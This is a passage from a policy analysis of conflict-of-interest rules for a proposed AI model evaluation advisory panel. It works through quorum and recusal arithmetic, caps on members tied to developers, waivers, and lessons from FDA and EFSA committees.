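The calculation also assumes that members withdraw independently, which will often be false. A developer that gives computing credits to several laboratories, for example, may have ties to several members. Suppose four of the nine have ties to one developer, whose cases make up a quarter of the panel's work. The average member withdraws from about 11% of matters, and the formula for independent withdrawals predicts a quorum 99% of the time. But all four withdraw together whenever that developer comes up, leaving five members, too few for a quorum. The panel therefore has a quorum for only 75% of its work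 and can never give formal advice on the developer with the most ties to its members.

Now suppose the four members have ties to four different developers, each with a quarter of the cases. The average rate of withdrawal is still 11%, but only one member withdraws from each case, so the panel always has a quorum. An appointing authority that only counts the members with ties would see no difference between these two panels.

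Spreading the ties across companies does not help with general questions. When the panel considers what tests all developers should run, all four members with ties lose their vote under item 7, whichever companies those ties are to. That leaves five voting members, too few for a quorum.

The clause therefore needs an eleventh item to limit how many members may have such ties at once. A limit of three would leave six who can vote on everything, which is just enough for a quorum if all six attend. If each member misses one meeting in ten, through illness or other work, a general question would have a quorum only 53% of the time. A limit of two would raise this to 85%, and a limit of one to 96%.

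A limit of two is probably best. The evaluator and the professor would fill both places once the professor had cut her credits, and the Comptroller would have to turn away a third expert with similar ties, even a better one. Lowering the quorum to five would raise the chance of a quorum from 85% to 97%, but then three people could decide what advice the Comptroller receives. It would be safer to let members attend remotely, or to appoint two alternates without ties who read the papers and vote when a member is absent.

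### When to exclude and when to recuse

Excluding an expert deprives the panel of her vote in every case, but the academy can nominate someone else. Recusal keeps her on the panel but removes her from cases about the company whose models she may know best. Unless there is an alternate, no one votes in her place in those cases.

Recusal sometimes leaves a member so little to vote on that excluding her would be simpler. Suppose half of the panel's work concerns general questions and the other half is divided equally among five developers. The evaluator withdraws from cases about two of them (20% of the work) and has no vote on the general questions (50%), so she votes on only 30% of the work. Her contribution to the general discussions may still justify the seat, but the panel could get much of it by hiring her as an adviser and giving her vote to someone without ties. If her employer had four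 developers as clients, she would vote on only 10% of the work, and the Comptroller should not appoint her.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), an EU agency that assesses risks in food, applies some unconditional restrictions to people who work for the food industry or hold financial investments in it, according to its *Trusted science*. It examines other declared interests individually to decide whether they are conflicts. The model clause likewise uses fixed rules for jobs, fees, shares and heavy funding, and recusal for weaker ties. Fixed rules suit the first group because those ties are easy to define and would affect most of the panel's work.

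A broad definition of a conflict can backfire if officials have to grant many exceptions. An older report by the National Academies found that the law treated so many relationships as disqualifying that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched". The FDA had to consider waivers at almost every meeting, which made the system look compromised. Item 5 is meant to avoid this by ignoring support below a tenth of income when deciding eligibility, but item 7 still counts that support. If that produced too many recusals, the legislature could exempt very small awards, such as a few thousand dollars of credits for teaching.

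In the 2007 Act on FDA's committees, Congress required the health secretary to review candidates' financial reports before appointing them, so that fewer would need exceptions later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*. In 2012, Congress replaced the Act's section on appointments with duties to recruit more widely. An AI panel needs both early screening and wide recruitment, because screening works only if there are other candidates to choose from. Committees without conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps impossible in some fields, according to an FDA-commissioned analysis reported in the Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study*.

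Waivers can restore a quorum, but they also give the appointing authority influence over the result. For example, four members might have ties to the developer under review, while the other five are split three to two against its safety tests. The Comptroller then needs a sixth voter and can choose which of the four gets a waiver. If he knows their views, he can pick one who will tie the vote and block the criticism, or one who will make it four to two. Limiting the panel to two members with ties makes this situation rare, but an alternate without ties would still be a better sixth voter.

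The legislature should be able to check whether the balance is right. FDA must report to Congress each year on how many people were nominated and willing to serve, how many seats were vacant and how many people missed meetings because of a potentially disqualifying interest. The Comptroller could publish the same figures for the AI panel, along with how many candidates failed the two-year rule, how often members withdrew and which developers' cases lacked a quorum. If, after two years, no one with recent experience testing models had accepted a seat, that would be a good reason to shorten the look-back to one year. If half of the cases about one developer lacked a quorum, the Comptroller should appoint fewer people with ties to that company.
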